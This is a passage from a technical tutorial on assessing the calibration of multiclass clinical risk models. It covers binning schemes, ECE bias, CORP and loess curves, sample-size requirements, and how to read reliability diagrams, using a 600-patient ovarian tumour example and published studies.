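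For a rare class, though, nearly all the cuts fall close to zero. The last of the ten borderline bins would combine all 25 patients above 0.2 with 35 below it, and a single point would represent all 60. Henning and colleagues found this pattern in a classifier that assigns codes to hospital notes. For the code they plotted, most equal-count bins had an average prediction close to 0, and the last one covered a very wide range.

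Their remedy is to split the predictions at 0.5 and make equal-count bins on each side, with at least five predictions per bin. Between 9 and 15 patients have a borderline probability of 0.5 or more, enough for one to three such bins. But 3 cases among 5 patients give a Wilson interval from 0.23 to 0.88, so a single bin is not very informative. The scheme makes more sense for its original purpose of averaging errors over thousands of codes.

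Merging neighbouring bins is the simplest repair. Joining the four upper borderline bins gives 25 patients with a mean prediction of 0.53, of whom 14 have borderline tumours. The observed frequency is 0.56, with an interval from 0.37 to 0.73. This interval is 0.36 wide, while those for the separate bins are 0.52 to 0.65 wide.

Merging bins loses detail. In the benign table, the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 has a mean prediction of 0.72, just outside the interval around its observed frequency of 0.50. Merging the three middle benign bins gives 40 patients with a mean prediction of 0.54 and an observed frequency of 0.40. The interval now runs from 0.26 to 0.55 and just includes the mean prediction. Since merging can make a gap disappear, the evaluator should set the minimum count per bin before looking at the outcomes.

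Bins on a log-odds axis address a different problem. The log-odds of a probability, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, stretch out both ends of the scale, so bin edges at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2 are almost equally spaced. Suppose these edges divide the 575 patients in the lowest borderline bin as follows.

| Predicted probability | Patients | Mean prediction | Observed cases | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 400 | 0.004 | 12 | 0.03 |
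| 0.01 to 0.05 | 110 | 0.025 | 9 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 65 | 0.11 | 15 | 0.23 |

A clinic that refers patients at a predicted probability of 5% or more would not refer the 110 patients in the second row, although about 8% of them have a borderline tumour (95% interval 4% to 15%). The equal-width table doesn't show this because it combines all 575 patients into one point. For a rare class with a low treatment threshold, I would use bin edges like these below 0.2. But they don't help with the middle of the range, where there are few patients, and a bin with no cases can't be plotted on a log-odds vertical axis because its log-odds are minus infinity.

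### Wide bins hide errors and narrow bins create them

The number of bins also affects any summary that averages over them. The most common such summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between mean prediction and observed frequency, weighted by the number of patients in each bin.

Wide bins bias the ECE downwards because errors within a bin can cancel. Nixon and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model makes 1,000 predictions. It makes 450 with 52% confidence, all wrong, and 550 with 58% confidence, all right. With ten equal-width bins, all the predictions fall between 0.5 and 0.6. The mean confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55, so the ECE is 0.003. If the predictions are grouped by their exact confidence instead, the ECE is 0.465.

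In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it. They also tested a recalibrated image classifier on 25,000 photographs. Its error seemed to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but with finer bins they found that it was at least twice that.

With limited data, narrow bins push the ECE upwards. Every gap counts as positive, so chance deviations above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. The size of the effect is easiest to calculate for squared gaps, which Kumar and colleagues use. If a calibrated bin holds $n_b$ of the $n$ patients and its true frequency is $p$, the variance of its observed frequency is $p(1-p)/n_b$. The bin's weight in the average is $n_b/n$, so the expected contribution of noise is

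$$\frac{n_b}{n} \times \frac{p(1-p)}{n_b} = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

Because the bin size cancels out, a bin of 4 patients adds as much false error as a bin of 400 at a given $p$. The total false error grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins.

The debiased estimator, which comes from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of this noise, $\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(n_b - 1)$, from each squared gap. For the borderline bin, with 3 cases among 4 patients, the squared gap is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and the correction is $0.75 \times 0.25/3 = 0.0625$. The result is negative, so the bin provides no evidence of miscalibration. For the top benign bin, with 420 patients, the squared gap falls only from 0.0078 to 0.0076. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of patients needed to estimate the squared error grows with the square root of the number of bins with this correction, and with the number of bins itself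 without it.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the upward bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They repeatedly drew 200 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of an image classifier, and computed a binned error with 15 equal-width bins. Over a million repetitions, the estimate was systematically well above zero. The best number of bins grew with the sample size, and equal-count bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width ones. Equal-count bins are still a problem for rare classes, because fine bins where most patients are improve an average over patients but don't show a reader of the diagram the parts of the scale where there are few.

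Small test sets can also miss real errors. In another of their simulations, with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, detecting a 2% calibration error took more than 10,000 samples. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% showed up reliably. Since 600 patients is barely more than that, a small ECE from a test set of that size is weak evidence of good calibration.

Roelofs and colleagues also propose a way to choose the number of bins. It starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time as long as the observed frequencies keep rising from the lowest-prediction bin to the highest. The method assumes that patients with higher predictions have the outcome more often.

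### Letting the data choose the bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) take this assumption further in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*. They show that ordinary diagrams of the same 92 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, look drastically different with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. Equal-count bins can also be unstable, often because several forecasts share the value at a bin edge.

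Their alternative, called CORP, has no settings to choose. It uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which works as follows:

1. Sort the patients by predicted probability and treat each distinct value as its own block.
2. Compare the observed frequency in each block with the one to its right.
3. If the frequency on the left is higher, merge the two blocks and compute their joint frequency.
4. Check the merged block against its neighbours on both sides, and repeat until the frequencies never fall from left to right.

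The ten invented patients below show how this works for one class. An outcome of 1 means that the patient has the class.

| Predicted probability | Outcome | Frequency after pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The first two patients cause no conflict. The third has the class and the fourth does not, so the frequency falls from 1 to 0 and the algorithm merges them into a block with a frequency of 1/2. The fifth and sixth patients do not have the class, so adding them lowers the block's frequency to 1/3 and then 1/4. The seventh and eighth both have the class. The ninth does not, so the algorithm merges the eighth and ninth into a block with a frequency of 1/2. That is lower than the seventh patient's frequency of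 1, so the algorithm adds the seventh to the block, which raises its frequency to 2/3. The tenth patient stays in a separate block.

The CORP diagram plots these frequencies against the original predictions. Each block appears as a horizontal segment and acts as a bin, here from 0.20 to 0.55 and from 0.65 to 0.85. The pooled frequencies come from isotonic regression, which is also a recalibration method. Of all curves that never fall, the isotonic curve fits the observed outcomes best under a wide range of scoring rules. Because it fits so closely, it follows noise in small samples. In the example, a single patient brings it to 1 at the right-hand end.

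Dimitriadis and colleagues show that CORP is statistically consistent, meaning that its curve converges to the true one as the sample grows, provided the patients are a random sample and the true frequency never falls as the prediction rises. A diagram with a fixed number of bins generally doesn't converge to the true curve. When a model can output any value between 0 and 1, the mean squared error of the CORP curve shrinks in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, so halving the typical error takes about eight times as many patients. When there are only a few distinct predictions, it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many. Equal-count bins can match the slower rate if their number grows with the cube root of the sample size, but CORP had smaller errors in nearly all the simulations, except when the true curve was almost flat.

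CORP diagrams can show uncertainty with either a consistency band around the diagonal, like Bröcker and Smith's bars for binned diagrams, or a confidence band around the estimated curve, which shows where the true curve may be. For a test set of 600, the CORP software computes both by resampling. In the CORP paper's simulations, the 90% bands had about the right coverage or were slightly too wide. The method assumes independent patients and a yes/no outcome, so each class needs its own curve.

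### Loess and spline curves

Medical statisticians more often draw a smooth curve. Loess fits a small regression at each point on the horizontal axis, giving the most weight to patients whose predictions are closest to that point. Restricted cubic splines join cubic pieces at a few chosen points, called knots, and continue as straight lines beyond the outermost knots. The R package CalibrationCurves, available from CRAN, draws a loess curve by default and offers splines as an option. In its guide's worked example, the curve shows an observed frequency of 0.05 at a predicted risk of 0.006, with a confidence band from 0 to 0.18.

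Smoothing uses data from patients with similar predictions, which works well where there are many of them. In a sparse middle range, even the nearest patients may have quite different predictions. A common loess setting uses the nearest 75% of patients for each local fit. At a predicted probability of 0.5, that means 450 patients, at least 425 of whom have predictions of 0.2 or less. Loess gives the most distant patients very little weight, but there are so many that they can still influence the curve.

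If no patients have predicted probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, loess and splines will usually still draw a line across the gap. Its shape depends on the patients at either end and on the smoothing settings, so two analysts could get an S-shape and a straight line from the same data. CORP has this problem too, because it joins neighbouring predictions with straight lines. As with empty bins, the remedy is to break the curve wherever there are no patients. A confidence band is of limited help, because it is usually calculated as if the chosen form of the curve were correct.

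### When one prediction has several observed frequencies

One-vs-rest curves also miss the kind of error in the earlier six-row example, where a predicted probability of 0.3 for class 3 corresponded to a frequency of 25% or 35%, depending on the other two probabilities. In *Assessing calibration of multinomial risk prediction models* (2014), Van Hoorde, Vergouwe and colleagues developed a plot that accounts for this dependence.

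With three classes and class 1 as the reference, each patient has two predicted log-ratios, $L_2 = \ln(p_2/p_1)$ and $L_3 = \ln(p_3/p_1)$. The method uses both to predict the actual outcome in a new multinomial regression:

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=i)}{P(Y=1)} = a_i + s_{i2}(L_2) + s_{i3}(L_3), \qquad i = 2, 3.$$

In the simpler version, each $s$ is a straight line. In the more flexible version, the $s$ functions are vector splines, which are smooth curves fitted to both equations together. If the model is well calibrated, the equation for class 2 reduces to $L_2$ and the equation for class 3 reduces to $L_3$.

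The regression estimates an observed probability of every class for each patient, and the plot shows these estimates against the original predictions. Because the estimate for class 3 depends on both log-ratios, patients with the same predicted probability for class 3 can appear at different heights. In the six-row example, a one-vs-rest curve would lie on the diagonal at 30%, but this plot could show two separate points at that predicted probability.

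Van Hoorde and colleagues applied the method to models for ovarian tumours (validated on 1,107 patients) and for residual masses after testicular cancer treatment (validated on 550). The flexible version has many more parameters than a one-vs-rest curve. In a test set of 600 with only 50 borderline tumours, some of the vertical scatter would be noise, so I would use the straight-line version.

### Choosing between bins and curves

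The statisticians object to bins mainly because their edges are arbitrary. For example, a bin from 0.2 to 0.4 treats patients at 0.21 and 0.39 as equivalent but separates patients at 0.39 and 0.41. The *Calibration* article recommends flexible curves and advises against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a popular significance test, partly because it sorts patients into artificial risk groups.

A binned table shows how many patients lie behind each point, and anyone can recheck it or merge its rows. Binning can also make the true calibration error measurable. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a model can output any value between 0 and 1, its true calibration error is impossible to measure without assuming that the true curve is smooth, which nobody can verify. If a model outputs only a few distinct values, an evaluator can estimate the error from the patients who share each value, given enough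 of them. This advantage applies to recalibration methods that put the final probabilities into bins, but not to a model with continuous outputs whose predictions the evaluator bins only for a plot.

Bins and a smooth curve can be used together. For the 600-patient set, I would publish a binned table with counts, using narrower bins below 0.2 for the borderline class and a single merged bin above 0.2. I would draw a CORP or loess curve with its band over the binned points. If the curve and the points disagree where there are many patients, the bins are probably too wide or the curve too stiff. Neither is very reliable where there are few patients.

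### How many patients a calibration curve needs

The usual rule is at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, resampled a large data set to test six published models and recommended at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. The *Calibration* article also gives 200 and 200 for calibration curves but notes that the effect of prevalence needs more research. It describes reporting only the calibration intercept and slope as defensible for small data sets.

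Later work suggests the rule is often too lenient. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that even 200 events and 200 non-events can give imprecise results, especially for calibration. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, considered a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with covid-19, 43% of whom deteriorate. They needed 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated, to get a 95% interval no wider than 0.3 for the calibration slope, which is the coefficient from regressing the outcomes on the model's log-odds.

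They then simulated 100 validation studies of each size, assuming a perfectly calibrated model, and drew all the curves on one plot.

| Patients | Events | Spread of the curves in most regions |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

With 200 events, a curve could therefore be well off the diagonal by chance alone. Riley and colleagues judged 949 patients a sensible target and thought the further gain from 2,137 was hard to justify. They recommend running this kind of simulation before any validation study and paying particular attention to the region around the treatment thresholds.

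The 200-and-200 rule also doesn't account for where the predictions fall. In the 600-patient set, the benign class just meets the rule, with 400 benign tumours and 200 others, but only 40 patients have predicted probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. The borderline class has only 50 cases. Reaching 200 would take about 2,400 patients, and the bin from 0.4 to 0.6 would still hold only about 24, for a margin of $\pm 0.2$.

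These calculations require the researcher to guess the model's true performance in advance. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single guess with a range of plausible values. A researcher can then calculate, for example, how many patients would give a 90% chance of a sufficiently narrow interval. Like the covid-19 calculation, this method is for yes/no outcomes.

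There still seem to be no published sample-size criteria for validating models with several unordered outcomes. Gehringer and colleagues listed them as a task for future research in 2023, and Riley and colleagues cover only continuous, yes/no and time-to-event outcomes. *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction* (2026) cites validation criteria for those same three types, but only development criteria for multinomial models. Its reference list is weak evidence that no others exist, but it is consistent with the other two sources.

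Until such criteria appear, a researcher can adapt the simulation. Each run samples with replacement from a few hundred pilot patients, picks an outcome for each sampled patient at random according to that patient's predicted probabilities, and plots the calibration curve for every class. After a hundred or more runs at a given sample size, the researcher can judge whether that size is enough by how widely the curves spread around each class's treatment threshold. The class that needs the most patients, usually the rarest, determines the size of the study.

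## Reading the diagrams: overconfidence, an empty middle range and classes that disagree

A class-specific diagram is easiest to read starting with the fullest bins. In the benign panel of the 600-patient example, the two end points represent 560 patients and the three between them only 40, so any conclusion about the model has to rest on the end points. The next step is to check whether the diagonal passes through each point's interval. If it does, the data do not show an error there, though they may not rule one out. Readers can then interpret the overall shape of the points.

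| Pattern | Where the points lie | Instance in the 600-patient tables |
|---|---|---|
| Too extreme (overconfident) | Above the diagonal at low predictions, below it at high ones | Malignant: 0.02 predicted, 0.06 observed; 0.925 predicted, 0.81 observed |
| Too timid (underconfident) | Below the diagonal at low predictions, above it at high ones | None; the malignant class would be if those predictions and frequencies changed places |
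| Shifted up (class underestimated) | Above the diagonal wherever there are many patients | Borderline: 25 cases predicted, 50 observed |
| Shifted down (class overestimated) | Below the diagonal wherever there are many patients | Benign above 0.8: 403 cases predicted, 366 observed |
| One class off, others close | One panel departs much further than the rest | Borderline total half of what it should be; benign and malignant totals within 8% |
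| Too sparse to judge | Intervals reach far above and below the diagonal | Borderline from 0.6 to 0.8: 3 of 4, interval 0.30 to 0.95 |

The malignant class is the clearest case of predictions that are too extreme. The errors at its two ends nearly cancel, so comparing the 143 malignant tumours the model predicts with the 150 that pathology finds would miss the problem. *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* (2026) reports the same pattern in 140 older patients with diabetes, with predictions too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. The calibration slope was 0.464, so differences between patients on the model's log scale were about twice as large as the outcomes justified.

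A shift usually looks like a bow rather than a line parallel to the diagonal, because the curve has to stay between 0 and 1. For example, *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of IOTA Simple Rules, the ADNEX Model* (2026) checked the risk of malignancy predicted by ADNEX, a widely used model for ovarian tumours, in women who had surgery. The slope was 1.022, almost the ideal value of 1, but the intercept (the constant in the same regression) was 0.865 instead of 0. A predicted risk of 10% therefore corresponds to an observed frequency of about 20%, a prediction of 50% to about 70%, and a prediction of 90% to about 96%. The predictions are too low but not too extreme, so the curve is above the diagonal throughout and furthest from it in the middle.

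Many real panels mix the two errors. The benign points start above the diagonal (0.05 predicted, 0.13 observed) and are below it from 0.30 onwards. If the only fault in a three-class softmax model is that all its logits are too large by the same factor, each class should cross the diagonal between one third and one half. The benign class seems to cross earlier, which suggests that its predictions are too high as well as too extreme. This evidence is weak because it depends on the sparse middle bins.

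### Points that carry little weight

Bins with few cases would stray from the diagonal by chance even if the model were perfectly calibrated. *AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Trichomonas vaginalis from Routine Gram-Stained Vaginal Smears* (2026) found good agreement at high confidence, where most predictions were, and deviations mainly in the middle bins. It suggests that miscalibration concentrates in ambiguous cases. That may be true, but the deviations could also be due to chance, and distinguishing the two would require the number of cases in each bin. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* (2026) interprets a similar plot more cautiously. Its 83 test images of premature babies' eyes showed broad agreement at both ends and wide Wilson intervals in several middle bins. The article says that these sparse bins limit precision, and draws no conclusion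 about the model's calibration in new patients.

A large gap in a nearly empty bin can also coexist with a good overall score. In *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability* (2026), a study of clinical document coding, most bins were poorly calibrated and the worst was off by 30.9 percentage points. The ECE, which reflects calibration for the typical document, was only 1.4 points, partly because the last bin was well calibrated.

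Equal-count bins let a reader work out how many patients each point represents. In *External validation of a machine learning model for classifying hospitalization outcomes*, Kosaruk, Ueangpaibool and colleagues (2026) drew a separate diagram for each of three outcomes in 237 hospital stays by Asian elephants in Thailand. They divided the predictions into ten equal-count bins of about 24 stays each and added exact binomial intervals. Bins of that size are large enough to show a large error for recovery, which had 184 cases. Only 17 stays ended in death, an average of fewer than two per bin. A bin with 2 deaths among 24 stays has an interval from 0.01 to 0.27, so Kosaruk and colleagues describe their calibration estimates for death as very uncertain.

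### What "above the diagonal" means

In a class-specific diagram, a point above the diagonal shows underestimation, but whether it also shows overconfidence depends on its position. In the malignant panel, the predictions at 0.02 and 0.925 are both overconfident. The point at 0.02 is above the diagonal, so the prediction is too close to 0, and the point at 0.925 is below the diagonal, so the prediction is too close to 1.

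Published articles often apply a single rule to the whole diagram. In *A lightweight deep learning framework for reliable microscopy-based diagnosis of cutaneous leishmaniasis*, Ahmed, Mwalili and Elbashir (2026) trained a neural network to detect a skin parasite in microscope slides. They call all points above the diagonal overconfident and all points below it underconfident. Infections were more frequent than predicted in most bins, so they conclude that the uncalibrated model was overconfident, particularly at low predictions.

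Their results fit underestimation better. After they applied Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the model's scores, the model classified every test slide as infected with 94.1% accuracy, so 94.1% of the slides must have been infected. The published rates match a test set of 143 infected and 9 uninfected slides, but the article describes a test set of about 58 slides, slightly more than half of them uninfected.

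Before recalibration, all 126 slides with a prediction above 0.5 were infected, so those predictions should have been closer to 1. Of the 26 slides below 0.5, 17 (65%) were infected, so those predictions were too close to 0, which is a form of overconfidence. The model therefore underestimated infection across the scale.

The two errors need different repairs. For a yes/no outcome, temperature scaling can only move predictions towards 0.5 or away from it. Ahmed and colleagues found that it raised the ECE from 0.120 to 0.156, whereas Platt scaling and isotonic regression, which can move all the predictions upwards, reduced it to 0.046 and 0.023. This is the pattern to expect if the main error was a shift.

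*Calibrated Variant Effect Prediction at the Residue Level Using Conditional Score Distributions* (2025), which predicts whether genetic variants cause disease, gives the same rule as the leishmaniasis article. *A Cross-Paradigm CNN–Swin Transformer Ensemble* (Habeb, Alnanih and Elrefaei, 2026) gives the opposite rule, that points above the diagonal are underconfident and points below it are overconfident. This is correct for its diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for four stages of dementia. Confidence here is the highest of the four probabilities, which cannot be below 0.25, so the diagram has no predictions near 0 that could be too low. A point above the diagonal means the top-ranked class was right more often than predicted.

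Readers who see either word in an article should first check what the vertical axis shows. The rule of Habeb and colleagues applies if it shows accuracy, but if it shows the frequency of one class, readers need to look at both ends of the curve. Authors can avoid the ambiguity by giving the direction and the range, as in "malignant tumours were more frequent than predicted below 0.2 and less frequent above 0.8".

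### When an empty middle range is a fault

Confident models leave the middle of each panel almost empty, as they should if the outcomes really can be separated that well. If a scan separated two diseases perfectly, the right predictions would be 0 and 1, and a model that gave every patient 0.5 would waste the scan's information. The end bins show whether the outcomes are that separable.

Counting exceptions, the patients whose diagnosis goes against a confident prediction, is a way to check for overconfidence. In the top benign bin, 420 patients have a mean prediction of 0.96, so about 17 should have a diagnosis other than benign tumour, but 54 do. In the lowest bin, 140 patients have a mean prediction of 0.05, so about 7 should have a benign tumour, but 18 do. The predictions imply about 24 exceptions among these 560 patients, but there are 72. If the predictions were right, the number would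 vary by only about 5 from sample to sample, so chance cannot explain the difference.

The histogram shows what share of patients fall in the end bins. Here the share is 93%, so a failure in those bins is a failure of the model as a whole. If they held only 10%, the same excess of exceptions would be a local problem. Separate histograms for patients with and without the class also show where the exceptions fall within an end bin. If the exceptions in the top bin cluster near its inner edge, around 0.8 to 0.9, the model has at least partly separated them from the other patients, but if they are spread all the way to 0.99, its probabilities give little warning that a prediction is wrong.

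Recalibration would not put many patients in the middle range. Replacing 0.96 with about 0.87 and 0.05 with about 0.13 would correct the average at each end but leave few patients in between. To give some of the 54 exceptions a middling probability while keeping the probabilities high for the 366 benign tumours, the model would need information that distinguishes these patients, and adjusting its output probabilities cannot provide that. An empty middle range after recalibration therefore does not show that the recalibration failed.

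In one lung CT classifier, the highest-confidence bin was well calibrated. *MLHNet-Lung* (Hanif, Ahmed and Raza, 2026) classified CT images as normal lung or one of three types of lung cancer, and tested the model on 1,300 images. Most predictions had a confidence between 0.80 and 1.00. In that bin, the mean confidence was 0.964 and the accuracy was 0.973, so the model was, if anything, slightly underconfident. Six wrong predictions had a confidence above 0.70.

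A calibrated model has to make some confident errors like these, though they can look alarming. Among 1,000 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.964, about 36 should be wrong. Six errors would be too many among 20 such predictions but too few among 1,000, so a count of confident errors can't be interpreted without the total number of confident predictions.

The figures in the lung study are not fully consistent, however. If the top bin held more than half of the 1,300 images and 2.7% of its predictions were wrong, it would contain at least 18 errors, but the study reports only six for all predictions above 0.70. The error counts imply a higher accuracy. Of the 1,300 predictions, 76 were wrong, including the six above 0.70, and 42 correct ones had a confidence below 0.70. That leaves 1,188 predictions above 0.70, with an accuracy of 99.5%. Both calculations suggest that the model is not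 overconfident at the top of the scale, but they give different estimates of how underconfident it is.

The images came from a public collection without patient identifiers, so Hanif and colleagues could not keep each patient's images together in either the training set or the test set. Images of the same tumour in both sets would make the classes look more separable than they are in new patients. The published diagram also covers only the top-ranked class, so an error in one type of cancer could cancel an error in another.

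Polarised predictions can be poorly calibrated. Ahmed and colleagues report that isotonic regression moved their predictions towards 0 and 1, and they say this makes the probabilities easier to interpret. The move was mostly justified in their test set, because nearly every slide was infected and many of the original predictions were too low. But the uncalibrated model for the 600 ovarian tumours is just as polarised, and a clinician who took its 0.96 at face value would miss three times as many borderline and malignant tumours as expected.

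### Why an error in one class appears in another

Because each patient's probabilities sum to one, a model that overestimates one class on average must underestimate at least one other. For any group of $n$ patients, let $E_i$ be the sum of their predicted probabilities for class $i$ and $O_i$ the number who have it. Both sets of numbers add up to $n$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} (O_i - E_i) = n - n = 0.$$

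In the 600-patient example, the excess of predicted benign tumours matches the shortfall in the other two classes.

| Class | Predicted cases | Observed cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 431.8 | 400 | −31.8 |
| Borderline | 24.8 | 50 | +25.2 |
| Malignant | 143.4 | 150 | +6.6 |

The differences cancel out when counted in patients, but not when expressed as percentages of each class. The excess of 32 is only 8% of the benign tumours, while the 25 missing borderline cases are half of that class. A small error in a common class can therefore correspond to a severe one in a rare class, so a reader who sees a slight sag in the benign curve should check the borderline panel next.

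The same equation holds within a single bin, as long as the same patients are counted for every class. The 420 patients in the top benign bin have 37 fewer benign tumours than predicted, so they must have 37 more borderline and malignant tumours than predicted. The model predicts about 17 of these, and pathology finds 54 (28 borderline and 26 malignant).

The three panels follow this rule, even though all of them start above the diagonal, as if the model underestimated every class at once. The lowest bins of the three tables contain about 54 more cases than predicted, but the top bins contain about 51 fewer, and the middle bins account for the remaining difference.

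Overconfidence alone can produce this imbalance between common and rare classes, so a shift in a rare class does not prove a separate problem with that class. When a model's predictions are too extreme, it gives too much probability to each patient's top-ranked class. Here that class is usually benign, so the benign total rises and the other two fall. Predicted probabilities for the borderline class are almost all low. Overconfidence pushes them lower still, and there are too few high ones to offset the drop.

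A model cannot have the wrong average for just one class, but one class's panel can have the wrong shape while the others are perfect. Suppose a model predicts (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) for 100 patients, of whom 70, 20 and 10 have the three classes, and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for another 100, of whom 30, 40 and 30 do. Class 2 occurs exactly as often as predicted in both groups. Class 3 is always predicted at 0.2 and occurs in 40 of the 200 patients. Only class 1 is off the diagonal, occurring at a rate of 0.7 where the model predicts 0.6 and 0.3 where it predicts 0.4. The model is therefore underconfident about class 1, even though its average prediction for that class, 0.5, is correct.

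Class probabilities sum to one, so readers can use the errors in some classes to check how a paper describes the others. Kernbach, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration*, predicted whether surgeons would remove all of a brain tumour, nearly all of it or less. In 174 patients at a hospital that had not contributed to the model, they found the predictions for complete removal "overconfident" and those for the other two outcomes too low. Since two classes were too low on average, the third must have been too high, so "overconfident" here presumably means overestimated. This is surprising, because complete removal was more common at the new hospital (64%) than in the development data (43%), and a model that carried over the old proportions would have underestimated it. The smallest class had only 13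 patients, so its curve is not very reliable.

The rule does not apply when a patient can have several diagnoses at once. Malik and Aras (2026), in *A lightweight hybrid framework integrating convolutional neural networks and fast Fourier transform*, sorted heart tracings into five categories that can overlap, with a separate probability for each. The curves for normal tracings and heart attacks were near the diagonal, those for two other categories were moderately off, and the curve for the rarest, hypertrophy, fluctuated. In this kind of model, all five probabilities could be too high together, and one curve cannot be inferred from the other four.

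### Six models for the same ovarian tumours

Ledger, Ceusters and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass risk models for ovarian malignancy*, show these patterns in a large clinical data set. They developed models on 5,909 patients and validated them on 3,199 later ones, all of whom had surgery. The models distinguish benign (1,988 patients in the validation data), borderline (259), stage I invasive (219), stage II–IV invasive (561) and secondary metastatic (172) tumours.

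Ledger and colleagues compared six algorithms: standard multinomial logistic regression, a ridge version that shrinks the coefficients, random forest, XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees), a neural network and a support vector machine. All used the same nine predictors, including age, ultrasound findings and the blood marker CA125. Versions built without CA125 had roughly similar calibration. The researchers drew a loess curve for each class at each centre and averaged them across centres, giving larger centres more weight.

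With CA125 as a predictor, all six models overestimated the probability of a benign tumour on average, the support vector machine most of all. All six slightly underestimated the probability of a borderline tumour. Both regression models and especially the support vector machine also underestimated the probability of stage II–IV cancer. Predictions for stage I and metastatic tumours were fairly well calibrated. The excess benign probability therefore came partly from the borderline class in every model, and in three of them also from stage II–IV cancer, where underestimation is much more dangerous.

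The study summarised each curve with a rescaled estimated calibration index, which is 0 for a curve on the diagonal and 1 for a horizontal one.

| Model with CA125 | Benign | Borderline | Stage I | Stage II–IV | Metastatic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.060 | 0.098 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.035 | 0.046 |
| Ridge regression | 0.113 | 0.240 | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.158 | 0.128 |
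| Random forest | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| XGBoost | 0.017 | 0.055 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Neural network | 0.042 | 0.114 | 0.058 | 0.005 | 0.155 | 0.075 |
| Support vector machine | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.271 | 0.279 | 0.069 | 0.192 |

XGBoost had the best mean and the support vector machine the worst, but a model's calibration could differ widely between classes. The neural network was very well calibrated for stage II–IV tumours and poorly calibrated for metastatic ones. Borderline was the worst class for four of the six models, including the two best. The support vector machine also scored badly on stage I tumours, although the study describes that class as fairly well calibrated overall, so a general description of a class may not hold for every model.

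Discrimination would have revealed little of this. The AUC for separating benign tumours from all the others was 0.92 for four of the models, 0.90 for ridge regression and 0.89 for the support vector machine. Net benefit was also almost the same for all six models, 0.33 or 0.34, at the usual referral threshold of a 10% risk of malignancy. The models differed more at higher thresholds, where random forest and XGBoost had the highest net benefit and the support vector machine had the lowest.

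The six models often disagreed about the same patient. For 927 of the 3,199 patients (29%), the highest and lowest predicted probabilities of a benign tumour were at least 0.2 apart, and for 16% they were at least 0.3 apart. The predicted probabilities of a stage II–IV tumour were at least 0.2 apart for 21% of patients, those of a borderline tumour for 8% and those of a metastatic tumour for 3%. Some of this disagreement reflects the support vector machine's miscalibration. Disagreement also varied widely between pairs of models. XGBoost and the neural network put 3% of patients on opposite sides of the referral threshold, while the neural network and the support vector machine, in their versions without CA125, did so for 30%.

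Even two perfectly calibrated models can disagree in this way. A calibration curve averages over patients with similar predictions, and two models can group the same patients differently while both match the observed frequencies. If one model gives a woman a 5% risk of malignancy and another gives her 25%, a clinician can't tell from the diagrams which estimate to use for her, even if both sets look good.

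## Putting numbers on miscalibration, class by class

Diagrams show where a class's predictions go wrong, but they make it hard to compare several models, or one model before and after a repair. Summary measures make these comparisons easy, but they leave something out. Most of the measures below can be calculated from the 600-patient tables. Where a measure requires individual predictions, the calculation gives each patient the mean prediction for their bin. For the borderline class, it uses the three narrower bins below 0.2 (400, 110 and 65 patients) because log-odds change quickly near zero.

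### Totals: the observed/expected ratio

The observed/expected (O/E) ratio compares the number of patients who have a class with the number the model predicts. If $y_{ni}$ is 1 when patient $n$ has class $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ni}$ is the predicted probability, then

$$\text{O/E}_i = \frac{\sum_n y_{ni}}{\sum_n p_{ni}}.$$

The ratio of observed to expected cases is 400/431.8 = 0.93 for benign tumours, 50/24.8 = 2.02 for borderline and 150/143.4 = 1.05 for malignant. A value above 1 means that the model underestimates how often the class occurs.

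The O/E ratio is easy to explain and needs no bins, but it compares only totals. The malignant class's ratio of 1.05 looks harmless because the errors at the two ends of the scale nearly cancel. A model that gave all 600 patients a 25% probability of cancer, the observed rate, would have a perfect ratio of 1.

### Calibration intercept and slope

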